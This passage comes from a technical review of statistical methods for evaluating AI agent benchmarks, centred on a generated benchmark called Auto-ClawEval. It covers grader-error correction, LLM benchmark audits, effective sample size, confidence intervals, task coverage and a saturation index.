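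variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here se and sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and n is the number of runs it scored. The audit contained m₁ runs in which the agent did the task and m₀ in which it did not. The first term is the ordinary uncertainty of a score based on n runs, and the other two terms come from the audit.

For the strict grader, with n = 1,000 and 100 audited runs of each kind, the corrected score is 73%, with a 95% margin of about 9 points either way. The uncorrected 60% has a margin of only 3 points, but it estimates how many runs the grader passes rather than how many the agent completes correctly. Most of the uncertainty in the corrected score comes from the audit, and running the agent on unlimited tasks would only reduce the margin to about 8 points, so money is better spent here on human grading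 than on more tasks.

The margin also depends on how people's judgments are split between good and bad runs. In this example nearly all of the audit's uncertainty comes from the sensitivity, so auditing 150 good runs and 50 bad ones would reduce the margin to just under 8 points without requiring more judgments. Nobody knows in advance which runs are good, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot sample.

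*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs of items. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. To estimate the margins of error, the researchers repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time with a new random sample of papers and slightly different error rates. They note that the method assumes the same error rates for all pairs.

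The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. A grader that passes 60% of good runs and 60% of bad ones has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.4, which makes the denominator zero, and its verdicts contain no information about which runs were good. The formula also doesn't help when a judge reports no faults, because dividing zero by the judge's sensitivity still gives zero, however many faults it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that recognized about a fifth of the known kinds of fault in a working transaction agent and reported no faults in one batch.

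### When error rates differ between models

People mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and grading errors may lower one model's score more than another's. In Auto-ClawEval, the rules on forbidden words and item identifiers could have this effect.

Suppose two agents each complete the task in 70% of their runs. The grader's specificity is 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for agent A and 0.75 for agent B, whose style it handles badly. Agent A scores 64.5% and agent B 54%. If an auditor corrects both scores with the average sensitivity of 0.825, they become 77% and 63%. The correction widens a false gap from 10.5 points to 13.5, because it divides the gap by 0.775 (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

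*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. It compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
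| Formula, with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human grades, refined with the judge's | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, where its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, compared with 1.38 on Qwen's. When the formula used the same error rates for both models, it put the wrong one ahead with high confidence. Using separate rates for each model removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. The last method, PPI++, starts from the average human grade for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to make that average more precise. It put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

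This judge was unusually bad, and a better one would cause smaller errors. But the shared correction also produced a false lead of 8.9 points in a comparison of practically tied models on mathematics questions, even though the judge's measured error rates for them were not clearly different. Fiedler recommends checking the error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models. For the eight models that Li and colleagues tested on Auto-ClawEval, grading 200 runs per model would take 1,600 human judgments. Auditing only the models whose ranking matters would take fewer.

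### Audits by language models

Human time is the main expense in checking benchmarks, so several groups have used language models to look for faults. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system for checking tasks that have a definite output and a grader. For each task, a single model call compares the instruction, the reference solution, the grading script and the software environment. Following the prompt, the model examines each in turn, then merges findings that one repair would fix. Ordinary code also runs some simpler checks. Each finding comes with the relevant lines of code, a severity and a confidence level, and a person decides whether it is right.

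Comparing a task's instruction, reference solution and grader is important because each can look reasonable alone. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction named a different data file from the reference solution. Another task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader looked for the drugs' ordinary names. These errors remained even though nine subject experts had helped review the benchmark before its release. BenchGuard's developers reported 12 defects in the benchmark, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them.

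Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of the 12 defects, and five models together found 11. When the models were also given programs that agents had written for the tasks, together they found all 12. These figures are weak evidence of how many defects BenchGuard misses, because the 12 came from its own audits.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a better test. Experts had already revised 17 tasks in a set of 50, and Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues. The best single model exactly identified 13 of the issues (54%), and the five models together identified 20 (83%). The revisions came from Phylo, a company where several of BenchGuard's developers work, although Tu and colleagues report that the revisions were independent of BenchGuard.

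The price of this coverage was many false alarms. The five models produced 383 findings on the 50 tasks, including duplicates, and 272 did not match a known issue. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints about scoring with no demonstrated effect | 112 |
| Objections to defensible scientific choices | 48 |
| Requests for information the environment already supplied | 44 |
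| Valid but unimportant clarifications | 44 |
| Strong evidence of a contradiction | 24 |

The last group covered five tasks. In one, the grader removed minus signs before comparing answers. In another, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned, a discrepancy that all five models noticed and the experts had missed. Sorting the findings took less than an hour, so the false alarms added little work.

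The whole audit cost $14.38. At the same price per task, auditing Auto-ClawEval would cost about $300. That is nearly four times what its tasks cost to generate, but still very little. BenchGuard would probably work less well on Auto-ClawEval, because its tasks have no reference solutions to compare with the rules. Tu and colleagues also haven't tested BenchGuard on tasks where agents use interactive tools.

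Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, gave the auditing model tools for exploring a benchmark's files. Using the same Claude model as BenchGuard, their system exactly identified 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues, compared with BenchGuard's 13. They ran a version of it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged suspected major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Reviewers checked 11 findings on tasks that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had not repaired and fully agreed with 8.

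An auditor can be more certain that a grader has a fault if it tests for the fault. In the Veritas project, Zhang and colleagues had one agent look for faults in a grader and write outputs that should expose them, while another tried to refute each finding. They counted a fault only after running such an output through the real grader. In one group of 82 tasks, 27 had at least one confirmed fault. Most of the faults made the grader too lenient. For example, the grader for a genetics task did not penalize an agent for listing genes that didn't belong.

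None of these audits measures sensitivity or specificity. A grader's fault may affect every run or almost none, depending on what agents do, so people still have to grade a sample of runs.

#### Scoring a benchmark without running any agents

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, an IBM study from August 2026, proposes four measures for customer-service benchmarks like τ²-Bench. None of them requires running an agent or comparing against a trusted benchmark. For two of them, an LLM judge rates from 1 to 10 how well the expected behaviour fits the customer's request and how well it follows the company's policy. The other two are the average number of policy rules that a customer's requests would break, and the share of all rules that requests in at least three tasks would break.

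The researchers tested the measures on 975 tasks written by five models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5.4. Benchmarks from stronger models nearly always scored higher, but this is weak evidence by itself because it assumes that stronger models write better benchmarks. For a more direct test, the researchers deliberately damaged the benchmarks by swapping the expected behaviours of 20% to 80% of the tasks, and the rating for fit fell steadily. One person also rated 50 tasks, and these ratings correlated with the judges' scores at 0.32 to 0.67.

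Two judges gave the hand-written airline tasks of τ³-Bench oddly low scores for fit with the request, 3.5 and 4.5 out of 10, about the level of benchmarks written by the weakest models. This is probably because the judges deduct marks for missing steps, and τ³-Bench usually states only the correct outcome, while the generated tasks describe each step. A short, correct answer key can therefore score worse than a long one with mistakes. The measures are better for finding suspicious tasks within one benchmark than for comparing a generated benchmark with a hand-written one.

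### Can the errors be multiplied together?

Faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading can all affect one score. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a simple way to combine them:

V(total) ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is the validity of the tasks. Caban suggests estimating it as the share of 100 sampled tasks that experts consider a fair test of the ability. V₂ is how closely an agent's results with simulated users match its results with real users. V₃ is how well the grader agrees with people, corrected for chance. If the three are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, their product is 0.42, so less than half of the validity remains even though each figure looks tolerable.

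Agreement between raters needs correcting for chance because raters can agree often without judging anything. Two raters who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree on 82% of them on average. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and language models, and 26 of them (47%) reported no chance-corrected agreement between raters. Caban and three language models classified the papers separately and agreed well on which ones reported it.

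They agreed much less on Caban's broader finding that in about 80% of the papers the measure was missing, unsuitable or incompletely reported. Neither percentage is an estimate for the whole field, because Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems and five of the 55 involved no rating.

The model has weaker support than the survey. Caban calls the product a heuristic and doesn't prove it. The model assumes that the three kinds of error are independent, and it multiplies quantities of different kinds. In the worked example, the strict grader's chance-corrected agreement with people is about 0.65, which would limit the validity of its scores to 65%, even though the correction formula can recover the agent's true rate because the grader's errors are known.

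Caban also could not measure V₃ for any of the benchmarks in the study. τ-bench, OSWorld and SWE-bench grade with fixed rules, so there is no agreement between raters to calculate, and even a perfectly consistent rule can be wrong. WebArena uses an LLM judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a study that compared that judge's grades with human grades.

The estimates of V₁ have problems too. Caban uses 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks, but that figure comes from the airline tasks, where the do-nothing agent scores 38%. The same agent scores 6% on the retail tasks, which would give 0.94. The 0.72 for OSWorld comes from broken graders in the Chrome section, and Caban acknowledges that this is a fault in the grading, not the tasks.

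For Auto-ClawEval, human-graded runs could be used to measure V₃ for at least the part of each score that comes from the LLM judge. The same runs would also give the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which are more useful because they show which way the scores are wrong and by how much.

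## Do a thousand generated tasks tell more than a hundred?

A benchmark score is an estimate that can contain two kinds of error. Random error comes from chance, such as which tasks the generator wrote and how the agent acted on each one, and it shrinks as the benchmark gains independent tasks. Systematic error pushes scores in one direction, and adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

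Take the strict grader from the previous section, which passes 60% of the runs of an agent that really succeeds in 73%. With 104 independent tasks, the 95% margin around the 60% is about 9 points either way, and with 1,040 it is about 3. The larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The typical error combines both parts:

typical error = √(systematic error² + standard error²)

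Going from 104 tasks to 1,040 cuts the standard error from 4.8 points to 1.5, but the typical error falls only from about 14 points to 13.

Random error also has two parts. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate them in a formula for the variance of an average pass rate:

variance = (τ² + average of p(1 − p)/N) / M

Here M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs of each task, p is the agent's chance of success on a given task, and τ² is the variance of p across tasks. Running each task more times reduces only the second term, while adding tasks reduces both.

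In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers a case where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Running every task a second time then cuts the variance by a third, and further runs can bring the total reduction to at most two-thirds. Some repetition would help with Auto-ClawEval, because scores can change from run to run even when the agent behaves identically. Li and colleagues note that the LLM judge's marks vary and that the mock services inject errors at random. But Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

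### What ten variants of one scenario are worth

The formula above assumes that the tasks are independent, and Auto-ClawEval's probably aren't. Its 1,040 tasks are ten variants of each of the 104 original Claw-Eval tasks. The ten variants have different stories but use the same services. An agent that misunderstands the calendar service will probably lose marks on several variants that use it, so each extra variant adds less information than an unrelated task would.

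The effective sample size expresses this loss as the number of independent tasks that would give the same precision:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

- **n** is the total number of tasks.
- **m** is the number of tasks in each group, here the ten variants of a scenario.
- **ρ** is the correlation between the scores of two tasks in the same group. It is 0 if one score says nothing about the other, and 1 if an agent always gets the same score on every task in the group.

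The formula follows from the variance of an average. If a single task's score has variance σ², the average of n independent scores has variance σ²/n. In a grouped benchmark, each task's score also has covariance ρσ² with the score of each of the m − 1 other tasks in its group, which raises the variance of the average to (σ²/n)(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff gives the formula.

If ρ is 0.5, Auto-ClawEval's effective sample size is 1,040 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 189. At a pass rate of 55%, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

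| Assumed ρ | Effective number of tasks | 95% margin at a 55% pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,040 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.1 | 547 | ±4.2 points |
| 0.28 | 295 | ±5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 189 | ±7.1 points |
| 1 | 104 | ±9.6 points |

Li and colleagues haven't published ρ, so the 0.5 is an assumption. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to attack prompts built from templates, using 0.1 as an example value of ρ.

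Estimates of ρ from other tests cover much of the table's range. Miller calculated standard errors with and without allowing for groups of questions. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages, allowing for groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, the ratios were 1.10 and 3.05. These correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.1 and 0.5, although the number of questions per passage varies.

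Auto-ClawEval's variants have less in common than translations of one question, which suggests a lower ρ. But different scenarios often use the same services. The 1,040 tasks involve only 34 combinations of services, or about 31 tasks per combination, so the real groups may contain more than ten tasks.

The published results allow a rough check. Claude Haiku 4.5's average scores in OpenClaw range from 15% to 98% across the 34 combinations, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the groups were equal in size and every task were scored pass or fail, this spread would imply a ρ of about 0.15. Partial marks usually vary less than passes and failures, which would make ρ higher. With 31 tasks per group, a ρ of 0.15 gives an effective sample size of about 190, almost the same as ten variants with a ρ of 0.5. The check covers only one small model in one harness, but it suggests the assumed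 figure is reasonable.

The scenarios may also overlap across languages. *Reward Engine* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own work, uses 104 Claw-Eval tasks that come from only 68 scenarios, because 36 of the scenarios appear in two languages. If Li and colleagues started from the same 104 tasks, some of their groups contain 20 variants.

#### More variants or more scenarios?

A benchmark with one variant of each scenario would have 104 tasks. If ρ is 0.5, using ten variants of each raises the effective number of tasks from 104 to 189, so the full benchmark gives less than twice as much information for about ten times the running cost. A hundred variants of each would raise the effective number only to 206. However many variants there are, it can't exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ, which here is 208.

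New scenarios are more useful. With the same ρ, 1,040 tasks consisting of five variants of each of 208 scenarios would be as informative as about 347 independent tasks, if the new scenarios really differ from the old ones.

This limit is most serious for category scores. Finance has 140 tasks, but rewriting, data analysis, file operations, memory and organization have ten each. Since every scenario has ten variants, each of these five categories appears to have only one scenario. The memory score, for example, probably measures how well an agent remembers things in one kind of situation rather than in general.

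### Do the two versions of Auto-ClawEval agree?

Li and colleagues also generated Auto-ClawEval-Mini, a 104-task version with one task per scenario. They write that scores on the two versions "differ by less than 2% for all models and harnesses", and conclude that the small version is a reliable substitute for the large one. Their own tables contradict the first claim. Of the 17 models and harnesses, six differ by more than 2 points:

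| Model or harness | 1,040 tasks | 104 tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6% | 51.4% | +7.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.4% | 44.9% | −4.5 |
| NanoClaw | 63.7% | 67.8% | +4.1 |
| PicoClaw | 53.2% | 50.0% | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 56.5% | −2.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 57.1% | 54.9% | −2.2 |

If "2%" means 2% of the score rather than 2 points, nine of the 17 differences exceed it. The average difference is 1.9 points, so the claim would be correct if it were about the average.

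The two MiniMax rows may contain a mistake. M2.5 completed 35.5% of the work on the large version, and M2.7 completed 35.7% on the small one. The other two completion figures, 43.8% and 45.0%, are also close. If someone swapped the models' results in one version, the true differences are only 1.3 and 2.0 points, but the other four exceptions would remain.

Chance could easily explain differences of this size. NanoClaw's completion was nearly the same in both versions, at 60.1% and 60.8%, but it broke a safety rule in 5.4% of runs on the large version and in almost none on the small one. With 104 tasks, scoring one task zero for a safety violation can lower the average by as much as one point. Four or five fewer violations are enough to explain most of NanoClaw's gain.

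#### What this means for rankings

The four highest-scoring models are in the same order in both versions. Below them, M2.5 moves from last place to fifth in the published figures, and M2.7 from seventh to last. Among the harnesses, NanoClaw rises from fifth place to second, 0.1 points behind NemoClaw. The small version can separate NemoClaw from PicoClaw, which are at least 15 points apart in both versions, but it can't reliably order systems within a few points of each other.

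The large version may have trouble with this too. If two models' scores each have a margin of 7 points, the gap between them has a margin of 10 points when the scores are treated as unrelated. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores, so much of that error cancels out in the difference. If the random errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the gap falls to about 7 points, and at 0.8 it falls to about 4.5.

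GPT-5.4's lead of 6.4 points over Claude Opus 4.6 would therefore be convincing if the correlation were 0.8, but not if it were 0.5. The published averages are not enough to calculate the correlation, but anyone with the score for each task could calculate the margin of error directly.

#### Why agreement would not show validity

Perfect agreement between the two versions would have shown that the generator produces batches of similar difficulty and that 104 tasks are enough to measure a batch. It would not have shown that the scores measure completion ability, because the same generator wrote both batches, using the same services, 15 kinds of check and LLM judge.

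For example, the generator might write a rule that wrongly withholds marks in a fifth of its tasks. About a fifth of each batch would then have the rule, which would lower both averages by about the same amount, so the two versions' scores would still agree. Detecting the fault requires evidence from outside the generator, such as human grades. Li and colleagues take the agreement as validation that automatic generation can enlarge a benchmark "without sacrificing evaluation quality", but it shows at most that the quality, good or bad, stays constant.

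### Calculating honest margins

Someone with the results of every task doesn't need to assume a value for ρ. For each pair of tasks in a group, Miller's method multiplies the amounts by which the two scores differ from the overall average. If the two scores tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the margin grows.

This method works best with many groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because they rely on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples. In its simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly gave accurate intervals at every sample size. Auto-ClawEval has 104 groups if its tasks are grouped by scenario and 34 if they are grouped by service combination, so the warning may apply.

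In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro and colleagues offer another remedy, developed for benchmarks such as DigiWorld, their set of phone tasks with varying data and appearance. They use Wilson intervals for the success rate on one version of a task and a hierarchical bootstrap for the score on the whole benchmark.

#### Wilson intervals

Suppose an agent succeeds in all three of its runs on a task. The most common interval, called the Wald interval, is

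p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/R)

where p̂ is the observed success rate, R is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in three runs, p̂ is 1 and the margin is zero. The formula therefore gives an interval of exactly 100%, although an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

The trouble is that the Wald formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate p that is compatible with the observation, meaning that

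|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/R)

Solving this for p gives an interval with the following centre and half-width:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2R) / (1 + z²/R)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/R) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/R + z²/4R²)

Three runs provide little information about the success rate, so the intervals are wide. The interval is 44% to 100% for three successes and 21% to 94% for two.

D'Oro and colleagues tested the Wald and Wilson formulas for confidence intervals in a simulation based on their DigiWorld results, in which agents had usually succeeded in every run of a configuration or in none. With three runs, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time.

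#### The hierarchical bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing results and seeing how much the average changes. The simplest version redraws individual runs, which treats every run as independent. A hierarchical bootstrap redraws the results at each level of the benchmark. For DigiWorld, it works as follows:

1. Keep all 15 apps, because the developers chose them deliberately and they aren't a random sample.
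2. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as it has. Draw with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Within each chosen scenario, redraw the configurations of data, appearance and other details.
4. Within each configuration, redraw the runs.
5. Average the results within each app, then across the apps.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

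D'Oro and colleagues tested the method on 200 simulated experiments with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs of each.

| What the bootstrap redraws | 95% intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Redrawing the scenarios matters because scenarios differed far more in difficulty than configurations of the same scenario did. The standard deviation of the success rate was about 25 points between scenarios and 5 between configurations. A benchmark with many configurations of a few scenarios would therefore look much more precise than it is.

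The simulated data had the same nested structure that the method assumes, so the test doesn't show how well the method works on data without that structure. In another simulation, with smaller differences between scenarios, the full method's intervals were wider than necessary and contained the true score every time. Redrawing only the runs still gave intervals that were much too narrow, containing the true score 60% of the time.

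On the real benchmark, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped even though each model made thousands of runs. On three apps, the Wald intervals showed a clear winner where the hierarchical bootstrap did not. D'Oro and colleagues estimated the loss from such overconfidence by multiplying the chance of picking the worse model for an app by the gap between the models. Summed over the apps, this expected loss was 9.8% with the Wald intervals and 6.0% with the bootstrap.

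For Auto-ClawEval, an analyst using the same method would redraw the 104 scenarios, then the ten variants within each, then any repeated runs. A more cautious analyst could first redraw the 34 service combinations. To compare two models, the analyst would use the same redrawn tasks for both and take the difference between their scores.

### Variety matters as well as count

Even an unlimited number of tasks can leave a ranking of models uncertain if all of them run in one harness. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measure how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between models. In simplified notation, their measure for one benchmark is

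reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_task/t + V_harness/h + V_rest/(t × h))

where t is the number of tasks and h the number of harnesses. V_model is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_task and V_harness measure how far the models' relative performance depends on the task and the harness, and V_rest covers the remaining variation. Increasing t removes V_task and V_rest but leaves V_harness untouched. If V_harness is half as large as V_model, for example, reliability with one harness can't exceed 1/1.5, or 0.67, while three harnesses would raise the limit to 0.86.

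Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 agent benchmarks. The reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the models themselves. Where the main source of uncertainty was the small number of harnesses, even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. Auto-ClawEval apparently compared eight models using only the bare loop, so its thousand tasks are better evidence about models in that loop than about the models in general.

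Tasks can also be redundant within one benchmark. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a procedure that selects tasks one at a time and skips any whose results correlate too strongly with those of a task already chosen. The procedure kept about 70% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, but very few in HumanEvalFix, where most tasks seemed to measure the same ability.

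#### Measuring coverage

A benchmark's coverage, the range of situations it includes, is separate from its effective sample size. A thousand independent requests to sort an inbox could give a precise score for sorting email, but that score would not measure how well an agent schedules meetings.

Keren and colleagues, who developed the TASTE generator, measure coverage by the sequence of tools in each task's reference solution. This ignores differences in wording, so two tasks with different customers and flights count as the same if they need the same tools in the same order. Besides counting distinct sequences, they use three measures:

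- **Edit distance** is the average weighted number of changes needed to turn one task's sequence into another's.
- **Type-token ratio** is the number of distinct short runs of tools divided by the total number of such runs, averaged over runs of two to six tools. In the sequence "look up, cancel, look up, cancel", two of the three pairs are distinct, so the ratio for pairs is 0.67.
- **Entropy** measures how evenly the tasks use the tools. It is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each tool's share of all calls.

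The table compares the corrected τ²-Bench with TASTE's extension of it. The first figure in each cell is for τ²-Bench and the second is for TASTE.

| Measure | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 50, 50 | 114, 114 | 114, 114 |
| Distinct sequences | 30, 50 | 75, 114 | 94, 114 |
| Edit distance | 3.76, 8.42 | 4.89, 7.07 | 4.32, 5.50 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.37, 0.78 | 0.39, 0.65 | 0.38, 0.71 |
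| Entropy, in bits | 2.60, 3.50 | 3.23, 3.38 | 3.86, 4.34 |
| Average number of calls | 2.84, 11.36 | 4.82, 10.66 | 4.53, 6.50 |

Each pair has the same number of tasks, so the gains come entirely from what the tasks contain. Keren and colleagues report the largest gains for the airline tasks, where edit distance rises by 124%, type-token ratio by 111% and entropy by 35%. Measured by entropy, tool use in τ²-Bench's airline tasks is about as varied as if they used six tools equally often, compared with eleven for TASTE.

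Some of these gains are less impressive than they look. TASTE samples only distinct sequences, so its perfect score for distinctness is guaranteed. Its sequences are also longer, which allows larger edit distances. Divided by the average number of calls, the edit distance for the airline tasks falls from about 1.3 to 0.7.

The type-token ratio is stronger evidence, since longer sequences also create more opportunities for repetition. But most of the improvement is in runs of three or more tools. For pairs of tools, the ratio rises only from 0.20 to 0.26 in the airline tasks and falls from 0.15 to 0.12 in the retail tasks.

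Keren and colleagues repeated the analysis using the shortest successful run for each task, keeping the reference solution only where no agent had succeeded. The number of distinct sequences rose from 40 to 50 for airline tasks and from 94 to 112 for retail, but fell from 107 to 102 for telecoms.

The same approach could work for Auto-ClawEval, with logged calls in place of reference solutions. Li and colleagues report how many services and categories the tasks cover, but these counts don't show how often the tasks require the same steps. A thousand tasks might contain hundreds of different procedures or a few dozen that recur with new names and dates. High coverage of tool sequences would not make the benchmark representative, because coverage doesn't measure how often real users need each procedure.

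## What does saturation mean for a benchmark that can be regenerated?

A benchmark with precise scores and varied tasks can still stop being useful if the best models all do equally well on it. The usual remedy for a fixed test is to write a new one. A generator makes a new test easy to produce, but new tasks don't always solve the problem.

Suppose an agent scores 98% on a thousand generated tasks. If it memorized them, it will do worse on the next thousand, so only the first batch is saturated. If it is good at the kind of task this generator writes, it will score about 98% on every new batch, which means the generator is saturated. The two versions of Auto-ClawEval came from the same generator, and their scores differed by only 1.9 points on average. Regenerating the benchmark with the same settings would therefore probably leave most scores about the same.

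### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and near the benchmark's ceiling, which they estimate from the best score any model has achieved. If the scores are alike but not near the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may become useful again when a new kind of model outscores the rest.

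Their index compares the best model with the fifth-best. Let s₁ and s₅ be the two scores and n the number of tasks:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the usual standard error of the difference between two pass rates, with √n in place of n. R is the gap between the two models' scores, measured in standard errors. S is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call S "very low" below 0.01, "low" up to 0.3, "moderate" up to 0.7, "high" up to 0.9 and "very high" above that.

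On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model in their data scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92, which is classed as "very high".

The square root is a practical choice because the benchmarks in the study range from a few dozen test items to several hundred thousand. With plain n, the largest ones would have tiny standard errors and almost always look unsaturated. But the choice greatly affects S. With plain n, S for MATH-500 falls to 0.14 ("low"), although the five models are within five problems of each other and all within ten problems of a perfect score.

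The formula also uses the best score so far as its ceiling, so the top model has always reached it, and S measures only how close together the models' scores are. Someone still has to look at the scores themselves to tell whether the models have saturated the benchmark or just stopped improving.

The labels can also be misleading, because a benchmark with "low" saturation can still fail to separate its top five models. Akhtar and colleagues treat models as statistically alike when R is at most 1.96, which corresponds to an S of 0.02 or more. They credit Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, with "strong discriminative power" because its S is only 0.22, but its R is 1.23, so its top five models count as statistically alike.

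### The index applied to Auto-ClawEval

The study does not include Auto-ClawEval, but the scores that Li and colleagues published are enough to calculate S. The calculation treats each mean score as a pass rate, which probably makes S somewhat too high because partial marks usually vary less than passes and failures.

On the full set of 1,040 tasks, GPT-5.4 came first with 58.8% and GLM-5 fifth with 50.1%. Using the square root of 1,040, about 32, as the sample size gives a standard error of 12.4 points for the gap between them, so R is 0.70 and S is 0.61, or "moderate". On the 104-task version, the first and fifth scores were 56.5% and 51.4%, and S is 0.95, or "very high".

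The same generator produced both versions, and the same models took them. Part of the difference is due to size, since the small version's scores would give an S of 0.84 if that version had 1,040 tasks. The rest comes from the narrower gap between first and fifth place, which may be due to chance.

The result for the full set depends almost entirely on how many tasks the 1,040 count as:

| Assumed number of tasks | Reason | R | S | Label |
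|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores size | 0.12 | 0.98 | Very high |
| 32 | √1,040, the default | 0.70 | 0.61 | Moderate |
| 104 | One per scenario | 1.26 | 0.20 | Low |
| 189 | Allows for similar variants, with ρ = 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.05 | Low |
| 1,040 | Counts every task as independent | 4.00 | 0.0000001 | Very low |

The row with 189 tasks is the most defensible because it at least reflects how the benchmark was built. If we assume 189 tasks, the index is low, but GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5 is slightly too small to be statistically clear.

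Even the "very high" result for the small version wouldn't show that models have mastered the tasks, because the best score was 56.5%. If the tasks and graders are sound, models clustered near that score would have stagnated with more than 40 points still to gain. The same scores would mean saturation if faults in the benchmark limit even a perfect agent to about 60%. To support their conclusion that current models have not saturated Auto-ClawEval, Li and colleagues therefore need an estimate of the highest completion an agent could reach.

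### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues calculated S for 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which AI developers had used repeatedly in their own reports. S was at least 0.7 for 29 of them and at least 0.9 for 14 of those. In a regression on the benchmarks' properties, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors.

The effect of age is modest. S was high for 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the previous two years and for 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that chance could explain.

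The formula for the index includes the test's size. If the scores stay the same, a test with four times as many items has twice the R², which turns an S of 0.7 into 0.49. This is reasonable because larger tests can detect smaller differences, but it means that the finding about size follows partly from the formula. Developers of generated benchmarks could also easily improve their figure by adding thousands of near-copies of tasks, which would lower S because the formula doesn't account for how similar the tasks are.

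The count of 29 also depends on the square root. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead of its square root, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% kept the same label.

Private test sets showed no detectable benefit, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so the analysis could have missed a moderate benefit. Akhtar and colleagues had expected fully synthetic benchmarks to saturate faster, on the theory that models learn the patterns in machine-written questions. These benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent, so it is too early to tell whether they will saturate faster.

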